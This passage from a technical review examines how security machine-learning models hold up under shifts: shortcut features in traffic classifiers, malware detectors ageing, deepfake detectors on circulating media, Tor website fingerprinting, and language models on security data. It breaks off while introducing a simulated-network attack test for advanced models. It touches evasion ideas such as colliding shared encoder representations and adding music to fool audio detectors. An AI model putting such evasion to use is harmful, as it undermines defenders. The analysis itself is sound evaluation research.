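If packet sizes and timing contain most of the useful information, a very simple method might be enough. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, tried one on 15 tasks from 12 datasets. They described each connection by the sizes, directions and timing of up to its first 30 packets. To classify a new connection, they copied the label of the training connection with the smallest total difference from it.

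On average, this nearest-neighbour method scored 2.88 points below the best published result for each task, and it beat the published result on two datasets of mobile apps. It did well partly because the datasets contain many duplicates. In more than half of them, over 50% of the connections had exactly the same sequence of sizes, directions and times as another connection. A random split puts many of these copies in both the training and test sets, even if each connection is kept entirely within one set.

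Duplicates also occur in real traffic, because many phones make the same request to the same server and software updates follow a script. A classifier in use would therefore meet them too, but a random split is a poor test of how it handles anything else. CIC-DoHBrw contains encrypted requests to the services that look up internet addresses. The nearest-neighbour method reached 98.66% there with a random split but 79.61% when Jerabek and colleagues tested it on services absent from training.

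More complex models kept a clear advantage on some of the harder data. On CESNET-QUIC22, which comes from a real backbone network, the best published model scored 80.87% and the nearest-neighbour method 72.91%. After training on mostly scripted connections and testing on ones that people had made by hand, the scores were 80.45% and 71.08%. Deep learning does add something to traffic classification, but the popular datasets are often too easy to show it.

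Keeping connections apart is also a fairly mild test, because the same computer can still appear on both sides of the split. Yu and colleagues used a stricter split that put all the connections a computer had started on the same side. The table compares the F1 scores from this split with those from a random split of whole connections.

| Model | ISCXVPN, random | ISCXVPN, machines apart | USTC-TFC, random | USTC-TFC, machines apart |
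|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% | 98.7% | 75.4% |

YaTC's lead over the linear classifier on ISCXVPN shrank from 28 points to about 4. On USTC-TFC, both pre-trained models led the linear classifier by only about one point. Much of what they had learned beyond the linear classifier seems to have been specific to particular machines.

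In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for such shortcuts before training any classifier. Their software, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each header field is associated with the labels, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). An expert then examines the highest-scoring fields. Some, such as addresses, may identify the label directly and must be removed. Others, such as sequence numbers, can stay if the software counts them from the start of the connection, which removes the random part. A third group reflects the network rather than the application and may need rescaling.

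This is more careful than deleting every suspicious field, since some contain useful information. But it depends on the kind of knowledge that learning from raw bytes was meant to replace, because a strong association alone isn't enough to tell whether a field is a shortcut or a real property of the traffic.

### Models designed around the protocol

Other researchers have stopped treating packets as text or pictures. *Less is More* (2025) argues that these conversions often contradict the protocols' specifications and add noise, and proposes a small table of traffic features instead. Huang and Yang also use a table, with a row for each packet and a column for each header field or time measurement. The natural units are patches in photographs, words in text and fields in packet headers. A byte in a header may contain part of one field or parts of two.

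Their model, called ProtoTab in the latest version, is still pre-trained by filling in blanks, but random fields and addresses are never blanked out, so the model might be able to fill every blank. It converts each field into numbers in a separate way, because 128 as a packet length means something different from 128 as the number of network hops a packet may still make. Attention then runs both across the fields of a packet and along the sequence of packets.

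To make the comparison fair, Huang and Yang pre-trained the byte-based models again on the same unlabelled traffic as ProtoTab and gave all the models the same fields. They kept connections apart and removed payloads and addresses. The table shows F1 scores on two datasets of modern encrypted traffic. CipherSpectrum is a newer collection by Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

| Model | CipherSpectrum | 120 websites |
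|---|---|---|
| Best byte-based model, frozen | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| ProtoTab, frozen | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| Best byte-based model, fine-tuned | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Decision trees on the same table | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTab's architecture without pre-training | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| ProtoTab, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 89.3% | 83.8% |

Most of ProtoTab's lead over the byte-based models came from its design rather than its pre-trained weights. Without pre-training, it was already 19 and 14 points ahead of them, and pre-training added another 7.6 and 4.7 points. Pre-training helped more on ISCXVPN, where it raised F1 from 54.6% to 68.5%. Unlike Pcap-Encoder, ProtoTab clearly beat decision trees that had the same information, so a neural network can be worth the extra effort when its assumptions fit the data.

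When Huang and Yang put the random fields back, the frozen model's F1 fell from 51.8% to 13.8% on CipherSpectrum and from 51.3% to 17.3% on the websites. This fits the argument about blanks that are impossible to fill, but the model received the fields as inputs and also had to predict them, so we can't tell from this experiment which change lowered F1. Removing the time between packets lowered F1 by 26 and 21 points. Byte-based models usually lack this information, because a packet's arrival time is not part of its bytes.

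*When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) also found that pre-training designed around header fields helps, though least on CipherSpectrum, where stronger encryption leaves less to learn from those fields. Removing packet lengths lowered average accuracy by 8.49%, compared with 1.25% for removing packet directions. One would expect this difference if length is the main thing that encryption fails to hide.

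### What a frozen test proves

A frozen test measures how well a small classifier can use a representation. A high score is good evidence that the pre-trained weights are useful if there is a suitable control. Random weights can do surprisingly well on easy data, as Lu and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Plain T5 is a fairly good control for Pcap-Encoder because it had the same basic architecture and input but no training on traffic. The difference between plain T5's 8.5% and Pcap-Encoder's 71.0% must come almost entirely from what the network learned about packets.

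A low score is harder to interpret because useful information may be present in a form the small classifier can't easily use. Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, examined the representations of ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba and netFound without fine-tuning the models. They used five datasets, two of them from real internet links.

The researchers first measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The average between different connections was 0.86, and for NetMamba on real traffic it was 0.99, so the models were giving very different connections nearly the same representation. The researchers then applied a fixed mathematical transformation that spreads such lists out, and trained a linear classifier on the result. NetMamba's F1 score, which ranges from 0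 to 1, rose by 0.35 on a dataset of Android apps, with no change to the model's weights. Testing the original representation with frozen weights would have badly underestimated how much information it contained about those apps. But the gain on another dataset was only 0.03, so poor scaling doesn't explain every low score.

Beltiukov and colleagues also compared the models' representations with features that experts commonly use, such as a connection's duration and packet sizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was only 0.14 for netFound and 0.03 for ET-BERT, and all the models matched less well on real traffic than on traffic from controlled experiments. Replacing the payload with other bytes hardly changed netFound's representations but greatly changed those of ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba, although an encrypted payload's bytes reveal nothing about its content. Much of these three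 models' representations apparently encodes noise, which a classifier then has to learn to ignore.

A frozen test also can't measure how good the weights are as a starting point. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiments, copied layers did worse than a network trained on the target when frozen, but slightly better when fine-tuned. ProtoTab's frozen score on the 120 websites was 32 points below its fine-tuned score, yet pre-training still improved the fine-tuned result by 4.7 points. The missing experiment for ET-BERT and the other byte-based models is a comparison of fine-tuning from pre-trained and random weights, with no connections shared between training and test data and with different numbers of labels. Pre-training that helped only when labels were scarce could still be useful to a security team, but the 97.1% and 10.9% figures don't measure that benefit.

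A model's success in a frozen test is also weak evidence that it will work on other networks if the training and test data come from the same place. Huang and Yang acknowledge that they did not test ProtoTab on another network, region or period. Its results are good evidence for a method that uses the structure of packets, but much weaker evidence that one organization could use a classifier trained on another's traffic.

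## Evidence from later data, active attackers and live use

A deployed detector always meets data newer than its training data. The source and target may then share a data type, field and task, and differ only in date. Attackers also respond to detectors, so the target changes, whereas learning theory assumes it stays fixed.

### Malware detectors over time

A random split lets a malware detector learn from the future. If a malware family first appeared in 2016, some of its members end up in the training data and help the detector recognize the rest, although a detector built in 2014 could not have known about the family. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

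1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period. Otherwise a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by noticing functions that Android added after the malware was written.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They applied these rules to 129,728 Android apps, training detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next two years. Drebin, which computes a weighted sum of hand-designed features such as permissions, had an F1 of 0.91 with a random split and 0.58 with the realistic one. MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns in how functions call each other, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99, but in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious.

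A deep network with the same input features as Drebin averaged 0.64 over the two years. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that its learned representation aged more slowly, though Drebin did better in the first few months. When they adjusted the share of malware in the training data, the gap shrank to 0.65 against 0.62. This weakly supports the idea that learned features last longer than hand-designed ones.

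*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, covers a much longer period, with over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. A fully connected network trained on the first two years had an F1 of 97.2% on held-out apps from those years, 56.6% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.6% on apps from 2018 onwards. Malware was rarer in some later years, which lowers F1, but the share of malware that the network missed also rose, from 2.5% to 52% and then 64%.

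In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) also tested larger neural networks. They trained only on apps from 2013. The table gives F1 scores for detectors that used features from the apps' files.

| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 91.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| Fully connected network | 90.6% | 43.1% | 28.2% |
| Transformer | 88.5% | 39.5% | 28.9% |
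| DetectBERT, another deep model | 89.6% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Deep learning gave no protection against ageing here. Combining these features with an app's runtime behaviour and a map of its function calls raised the transformer's score for the last period to 43.4%, but Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination for each period, which inflates the result. Their team overlaps with the LAMDA team, and both datasets come from the same archive, so the two studies are not independent. Haque and colleagues also tested the decision trees on an older dataset, where the score fell much less, from 86.0% to 68.2%.

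The decline isn't steady either. In LAMDA, scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. A team therefore can't assume that a detector will lose as much every year as it did in its first.

Some of the change is deliberate. The Android trojan SoumniBot obscures its manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components and supplies many of the features these detectors use. But ordinary software changes too, and Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones. In LAMDA, the fully connected network's false alarm rate stayed between 1% and 4%, so its performance fell mainly because it missed more malware. The data can't show how much of the missed malware was designed to evade detection.

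### How far new labels restore accuracy

A team can slow the decline by labelling some new files each month and retraining. In active learning, software chooses the files whose labels should help most, often those the detector is least sure about. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this on their Android data. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of choosing files, on newer Android apps and 1.5 million Windows programs. The table gives F1 scores, with the best selection method used for each of the last two rows.

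| Data and detector | No update | 1% of new files labelled | 10% labelled | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 2015–2016, Drebin | 57.7% | 70.8% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Android 2015–2016, MaMaDroid | 31.7% | 45.6% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| Android 2020–2022, random forest | 78.1% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Windows, random forest | 66.3% | 78.3% | 90.4% | 91.4% |

Labelling 1% of the new files gave between a third and slightly more than half of the improvement from labelling all of them, and labelling 10% gave at least four fifths. None of these detectors is a deep network, so the figures may not hold for deep networks.

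Whether labeling 10% of the files is practical depends on how many there are. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. At that rate, labeling 1% of their new apps (709 over two years) would take about nine working days. Ten percent of the Windows programs is nearly 150,000 files, which would take more than five years.

The choice of which files to label matters most when there are few labels. On the newer Android apps, labelling a random 1% did not improve the random forest, and some selection methods made it worse than if it had not been updated.

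Letting the detector label new files itself takes almost no human effort, but it made detection worse on the Windows programs. A detector that retrained on its own most confident answers reached an F1 of at best 60.9%, compared with 66.3% without any update. It was confidently wrong about some new files, and retraining reinforced those mistakes. Self-labelling did help when Minnei and colleagues first retrained the detector on a small number of expert labels. *CITADEL* (2025) describes a similar combination for Android, on the grounds that there is too much malware to keep labelling it by hand.

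Over longer periods, performance falls even with regular new labels. Kamol and colleagues tested an adaptation method by Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner with 400 new labels a month, about a week's work at 80 a day. It scored 95.9% on apps from 2014, 87.0% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 70.5% on later ones, which is about twice the score of the detectors without updates. Another method, CADE, fell to 20.6%. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, also warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

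These results fit the distinction between reusing a training method and reusing the weights it produces. With recent labels, the same method kept producing useful malware detectors, but its earlier weights lost much of their value within a few years.

### Forged media in circulation

Deepfakes are images, video or audio generated or altered with AI. Developers usually test deepfake detectors on forgeries that researchers made with a few known tools. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most of it came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service run by the researchers' organization. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

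They ran nine published detectors with their original weights, then fine-tuned each on 60% of the new data and tested it on the rest. The table gives AUC.

| Detector | Media type | Developers' test data | Circulating media | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
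| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so most of these detectors lost nearly all their ability to separate real images from fake ones. UFD, the CLIP-based detector meant to work on unfamiliar generators, labelled almost every circulating image as fake.

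The collection is probably harder than ordinary social media content, because people tended to submit items that they couldn't judge themselves. It also contains forgeries that the detectors were not built for. For example, most video detectors assume that a forgery affects the whole video, and accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mix real and fake faces.

Fine-tuning greatly improved the audio detectors and two of the three video detectors. Their architectures could therefore learn the new task from suitable data, and the failure was mostly due to the old weights. The image detectors had only about 1,200 images to learn from, and two of them barely improved. However, the training and test data came from the same collection and year, so the fine-tuned scores don't show how well the detectors would do on forgeries from 2025.

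Commercial detectors did better than published detectors using their original weights. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Trained analysts disagreed with each other on fewer than 10% of items, so Chandra and colleagues expect a good detector to exceed 90% accuracy. The audio score is probably too high. When the team couldn't establish a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake, so some of the labels depend on commercial detectors' own results.

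*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection services also found a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real-world material.

### Weaknesses that detectors share

Many security teams may build on the same few pre-trained models, which creates a risk that separately designed detectors would not have. Suppose ten companies use the same frozen encoder and each trains its own small classifier on top. If an attacker alters a malicious file until the encoder gives it the same representation as a harmless one, all ten classifiers receive identical inputs for the two files, so none can distinguish them, whatever data it was trained on. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which anyone can download if it is public, but doesn't need access to any company's detector.

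Fine-tuning weakens this argument because it changes each company's encoder differently, so an input that fools the original may no longer fool every copy. But fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so many weaknesses could remain.

Detectors can also share a weakness without sharing weights. Chandra and colleagues found that background music lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned audio detectors by about 18% on average and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26%. Forgers often add music anyway, and doing so requires no knowledge of the detector. The three detectors have different architectures, and the likely cause of the weakness is too little music in their training data. This example shows that one simple change can hurt several detectors, but it does not show how often detectors inherit weaknesses from the pre-trained model they are built on. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake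 Detection* cites a similar result for the Sumsub benchmark, in which simple changes to media quality defeated most open-source detectors.

### Recognizing websites in genuine Tor traffic

Tor is a network that hides which websites a person visits. It sends encrypted traffic through three relays. The first relay receives the user's address and the last receives the website's, but neither receives both. Website fingerprinting is an attack that tries to identify the site from the amount, direction and timing of the traffic near the user. Convolutional networks have done this very accurately in laboratories, where automated browsers produce the traffic.

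In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) ran the first evaluation of website fingerprinting on real users' traffic. They recorded it at the last relay, where they could see which sites were visited without knowing who visited them. The attack's accuracy exceeded 95% when it had to recognize five popular sites, but was below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100.

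They also compared training data. On one set of five sites, a classifier trained on automated visits had an average precision of 0.03 on real traffic, where 1 is perfect, while one trained on real visits reached 0.52. Both used the same encoder, which the researchers had trained on real traffic, so a suitable representation did not make up for unrealistic examples. Training on automated visits first and then adding real ones also gave 0.52, so the automated visits did not improve average precision. This was the most favourable set of sites, and precision was as low as 0.02 on some others even with real training data.

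*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) helps explain the difference. It compares 13.9 million real Tor connections, recorded in 2023, with 28 datasets from earlier research, which consist mostly of automated visits to popular home pages. Half of the real connections carried no more than about 10 KB, while over 90% of web pages are larger than 450 KB, so most connections probably did not load a full page. Of the 1.1 million sites in the data, 80% appeared only once.

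In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) dispute the conclusion that the attack is impractical on a large scale. They ran a first relay and used real users' traffic as background, without trying to identify it. Their own automated browsers visited the pages that the attack had to find. The table gives F1 scores when background visits were ten times as common as visits to those pages.

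| Attack | Standard laboratory data | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Trained and tested on both | UK data, same period | UK data, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.547 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.685 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 0.653 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.754 |
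| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 | 0.966 | 0.622 |

Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes had the best laboratory scores, but both failed almost completely on another network. They rely heavily on timing, which differs between networks, while Deep Fingerprinting uses only the direction of the traffic. Training on data from both networks restored their accuracy. Robust Fingerprinting was still the best of the five models after six months, so a model that copes well with time may still be useless on another network, and the two kinds of shift should be tested separately.

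The two studies' results can be reconciled. Shadbeh and colleagues point out that Cherubin and colleagues' attacker could label only whole sites, not individual pages, which made learning harder. But in Shadbeh and colleagues' own study, automated browsers made the visits that the attacks had to find, in both training and testing. Their results are good evidence that real background traffic doesn't defeat the attack, but they don't show that a model trained on automated visits can recognize a real person's visits, which is where Cherubin and colleagues' classifier did badly.

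Changes to Tor also matter. A newer feature splits a user's traffic over two routes to make browsing faster, so a single relay may carry only part of each visit. With it on, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 between Australia and Canada was 0.379, even though the researchers had trained it on split traffic.

The attack also becomes less reliable when its targets are rare. Trained with 20,000 background examples, Deep Fingerprinting found 90% of the target visits and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the others. At those rates, about 80% of its matches would be correct if there were 100 other visits for every target visit, but only about 31% if there were 1,000.

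### How false alarms overwhelm a detector

Rare attacks cause the same problem for defenders. Suppose a company's network produces one million events a day, 100 of which are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of the attacks. The detector works well on the network where its developers trained it, but its false alarm rate rises when the company moves it to another network.

| | Original network | New network |
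|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, the original network requires about 11 people working eight-hour days, and the new one requires about 105. A study that reported only accuracy would not show this difference, and transfer would seem almost perfect.

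Catching more attacks would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks on the original network, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless events. Few of the experiments on unfamiliar networks come close to that rate.

The calculation also affects how to read good results from live services. Chandra and colleagues' study is partly an account by the operator of TrueMedia.org, which opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public that September. The study's clearest success is the best commercial image detector, which found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. That makes it useful to a journalist checking a suspicious picture.

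The same detector would be less reliable at screening everything people post. Judging from its published scores, about 60% of the test images were fake, and it wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the real ones. If only one image in 100 were fake, about 40% of its alarms would be correct, although rounding in the scores makes this figure uncertain.

The account also leaves out details a buyer would want. Contracts with the vendors kept the commercial results anonymous, so readers can't tell which product did well. When a detector failed to process a file, the researchers left that file out of its score, but a live service would have to either give the user an answer or leave them without one.

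Any operator will find it hard to avoid the largest omission, which is the attacks that nobody notices. TrueMedia.org received only media that somebody already suspected, so a forgery convincing enough to fool everyone would never have reached it. Similarly, analysts who investigate a company's intrusion alarms can count the false ones, but they seldom learn how many attacks raised no alarm.

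## Evaluations of general-purpose language models on security data

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a broad collection of web pages, books, program code and other documents. People can then describe a task to it in words, and the same weights can summarize a threat report, explain a log line or look for a flaw in a program without further training. A single set of weights that worked well on every kind of security data would be a much stronger form of domain independence than the one Thaler and colleagues described in 2018, which mainly concerned methods.

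### Transfer or coverage

In earlier transfer experiments, the source and target domains were clearly different, such as photographs and malware images, or two companies' networks. A general-purpose language model's training data is so broad that it may include the target domain. Program code, descriptions of known flaws, sample logs and security reports are all on the web, so developers have probably trained on many of them. A model that explains a log correctly may have been trained on thousands like it, in which case it didn't need to transfer knowledge to an unfamiliar domain.

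Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' compression models did well only on data types in their training sets.

Coverage is just as useful as transfer to a security team whose data resemble what is online. But the two lead to different failures. A model that relies on coverage should do well on public reports and popular programming languages, and worse on a company's private log format or the signals from an unusual sensor.

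### How other data reach a language model

The simplest way to give a language model other kinds of data is to write them as text. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, turned each network flow into a string of field names and values, such as "IN_PKTS=12". This gives the model the field names, which an ordinary classifier doesn't receive. But it also turns quantities into characters, so the model has to learn what amount the digits represent, whereas a decision tree can directly check whether a connection had more than 1,000 packets. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also notes that intrusion data are often numerical tables, while language models were designed for text.

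Fine-tuning can adapt the model to the converted data. Atif and Ali used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, about 0.82% of the total in their case.

A language model can also work alongside a specialist program that analyzes the raw data. The same survey describes HuntGPT, in which a random forest detects intrusions and GPT-3.5 Turbo helps explain the results to an operator. The language model may be very helpful, but the system does not use its weights to detect intrusions.

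### Threat reports and descriptions of flaws

Written security information should suit language models best. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with Cisco's Foundation-Sec series, which started from Meta's general model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Cisco continued that model's pre-training on 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of security text, then made one version that follows instructions and another that writes out its reasoning before answering.

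The table gives scores on six of the ten benchmarks. In the first two tasks, the model reads a description of a flaw and names the underlying type of weakness from a standard public list.

| Task | Llama 8B | Foundation-Sec, instructions | Foundation-Sec, reasoning | Llama 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of weakness | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Same task, recent flaws | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
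| Extract attack techniques from threat descriptions | 13.2% | 35.8% | 49.1% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| Answer questions on threat intelligence | 60.7% | 65.0% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 81.9% |
| Answer questions that need several steps | 33.5% | 36.4% | 41.1% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Answer general security questions (SecBench) | 74.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 84.2% | 88.8% |

Extra security training clearly helped the small model name weaknesses and extract techniques, though the extraction test had only 60 examples. It didn't improve general security knowledge, where both Foundation-Sec versions scored slightly below Llama 8B. The gains can't all come from security text, because Cisco's later training stages included mathematics, programming and general instructions.

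GPT-5 beat the reasoning version on eight of the ten benchmarks and narrowly lost on the other two. So a general model was usually the better choice on accuracy alone, even before GPT-6.

The advantage of specialized models has also depended on which general models they were compared with. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes the instruction-following version as the best at naming weaknesses, ahead of GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 outperformed that version, and only the newer reasoning version outperformed them. Small specialized models can still be practical. Cisco uses a later 8-billion-parameter version in a product that monitors who logs in, from where and on which device.

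### Logs

Logs are partly ordinary language, but a single line often looks harmless unless one knows what is normal for the system. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) tested language models on logs from two supercomputers (BGL and Thunderbird) and a file system (HDFS). They trained on earlier logs and tested on later ones. The table gives F1 scores.

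| How they used the model | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 60.9% | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 65.3% | 64.9% | 52.6% |
| Frozen, with a new final layer | 88.0% | 69.1% | 98.1% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| RoBERTa, a much smaller model, fine-tuned | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

The prompting scores may even overstate performance, because they exclude any answer that was not a valid label. The frozen model's results show that a representation's usefulness can vary greatly within one data type. On Thunderbird, its representation held nearly everything a classifier needed, but on HDFS it was far behind the fine-tuned version. There was no random-weight control, so the Thunderbird score may only mean that the anomalies in that dataset are easy to separate.

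With local labels, a small model could do almost as well as a large one. DeepSeek-7B averaged 99.2% across the three datasets, and RoBERTa averaged 98.3%. Among three versions of GPT-2, however, the average rose from 57.0% for the smallest to 94.8% for the largest. Most of that gain came from HDFS and Thunderbird, while all three did about equally well on BGL. The best models' near-perfect scores support reusing language models after fine-tuning, but the training and test logs always came from the same system, so the scores don't show that a detector trained on one system works on another.

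The largest models in this study had about 8 billion parameters, so the poor prompting results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Other comparisons also used older models. For example, *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.

Comparisons with older specialist methods also need care. *TriCalRAG* (2026) compares language models with a new implementation of DeepLog. DeepLog's initial F1 of 0.913 was inflated because the test used normal sequences from its training data. In the corrected test, DeepLog flagged 74% of the sequences, although only half were anomalous. That test had 120 incidents and the language models' test had 600, so the study doesn't establish which approach is better.

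### Network records

Atif and Ali compared RoBERTa, fine-tuned on flow records written as text, with XGBoost, trained on the same records in numeric form. They used versions of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018, that have the same columns, and balanced them so that half the flows were attacks.

| Test | XGBoost, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 | 99.7% | 99.4% |
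| Trained and tested on CIC-IDS2018 | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CIC-IDS2018 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Trained on CIC-IDS2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| UNSW-NB15, with attacks altered to look more normal | 77.2% | 94.5% |

On CIC-IDS2018, RoBERTa trained on the other network wrongly flagged 78% of harmless flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost. Flagging every flow would have given an F1 of 66.7%, slightly better than RoBERTa's. When the training and test networks were swapped, both models missed over 96% of attacks. Pre-training on text therefore did not solve the problem that earlier detectors had on unfamiliar networks.

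XGBoost's 15-point lead is probably inflated. Atif and Ali tried three sets of input fields and kept the one that gave XGBoost the highest F1 on CIC-IDS2018 (81.2%, compared with 4.9% and 2.8% for the other two). XGBoost therefore benefited indirectly from the target's labels, and Atif and Ali did not choose fields to suit RoBERTa in the same way. RoBERTa's results also come from a single training run.

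RoBERTa did much better when the attacks' measurements were moved halfway towards the average harmless flow. This is a point in favour of language models, but the change was made to the recorded numbers, and a real attacker might not be able to produce traffic that matches them.

Other studies that Atif and Ali describe suggest that a larger or more specialized language model adds little here. Bui, Boffa and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was no better than the much smaller BERT, and that models pre-trained on security text or program code gained only about one percentage point. BERT's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% when it was tested on later, unfamiliar attacks. Mehavilla and colleagues found that pre-training was more useful for reducing the amount of training data needed. Pre-trained language models were close to their best with 10,000 examples per class, while other neural networks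 needed substantially more. XGBoost still performed slightly better, with an F1 of about 0.97 against 0.96.

### Source code and compiled programs

General models can use more of their breadth on source code because they can search a whole project, whereas most earlier vulnerability detectors judged one function at a time. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could run read-only commands to search a project and open its files. Each model received a general description of a type of weakness and had to name the files that contained it. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 290 real projects.

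Cisco built its Antares models by further training small general models from IBM on security questions, code searches and this kind of task. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, came close to GPT-5.5 and beat general models more than 200 times its size. Training for the task therefore mattered more than size, at least among models with public weights.

The winning scores were still low. Antares-3B had an F1 of 0.223, about what a model would get if 22% of the files it named were vulnerable and it found 22% of the vulnerable files. Cisco built the models and the benchmark, and it trained Antares to work with the kind of restricted commands the benchmark uses. GPT-5.5 might do better if it could choose its own tools. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported that Cisco was holding back Antares-3B, which makes that model's result harder for others to check.

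There is less evidence of this kind for compiled code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code). According to Digital Today, the model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. The result is impressive, but it covers only one task and compares the model with a human, not with a specialist network such as XDA.

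A general model may also not need to process raw bytes, because it can run a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and work from that text. XDA had to learn a representation of raw bytes, so its success and a general model's success are evidence for different things.

Models have also found flaws in working products. Geller (2026) reports flaws that AI found in internet-connected devices in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the most difficult level.

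### The strongest models in a simulated network

The clearest demonstration of what the strongest models can do came on December 1, 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network in which a model has to plan and carry out a complete attack without human help. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

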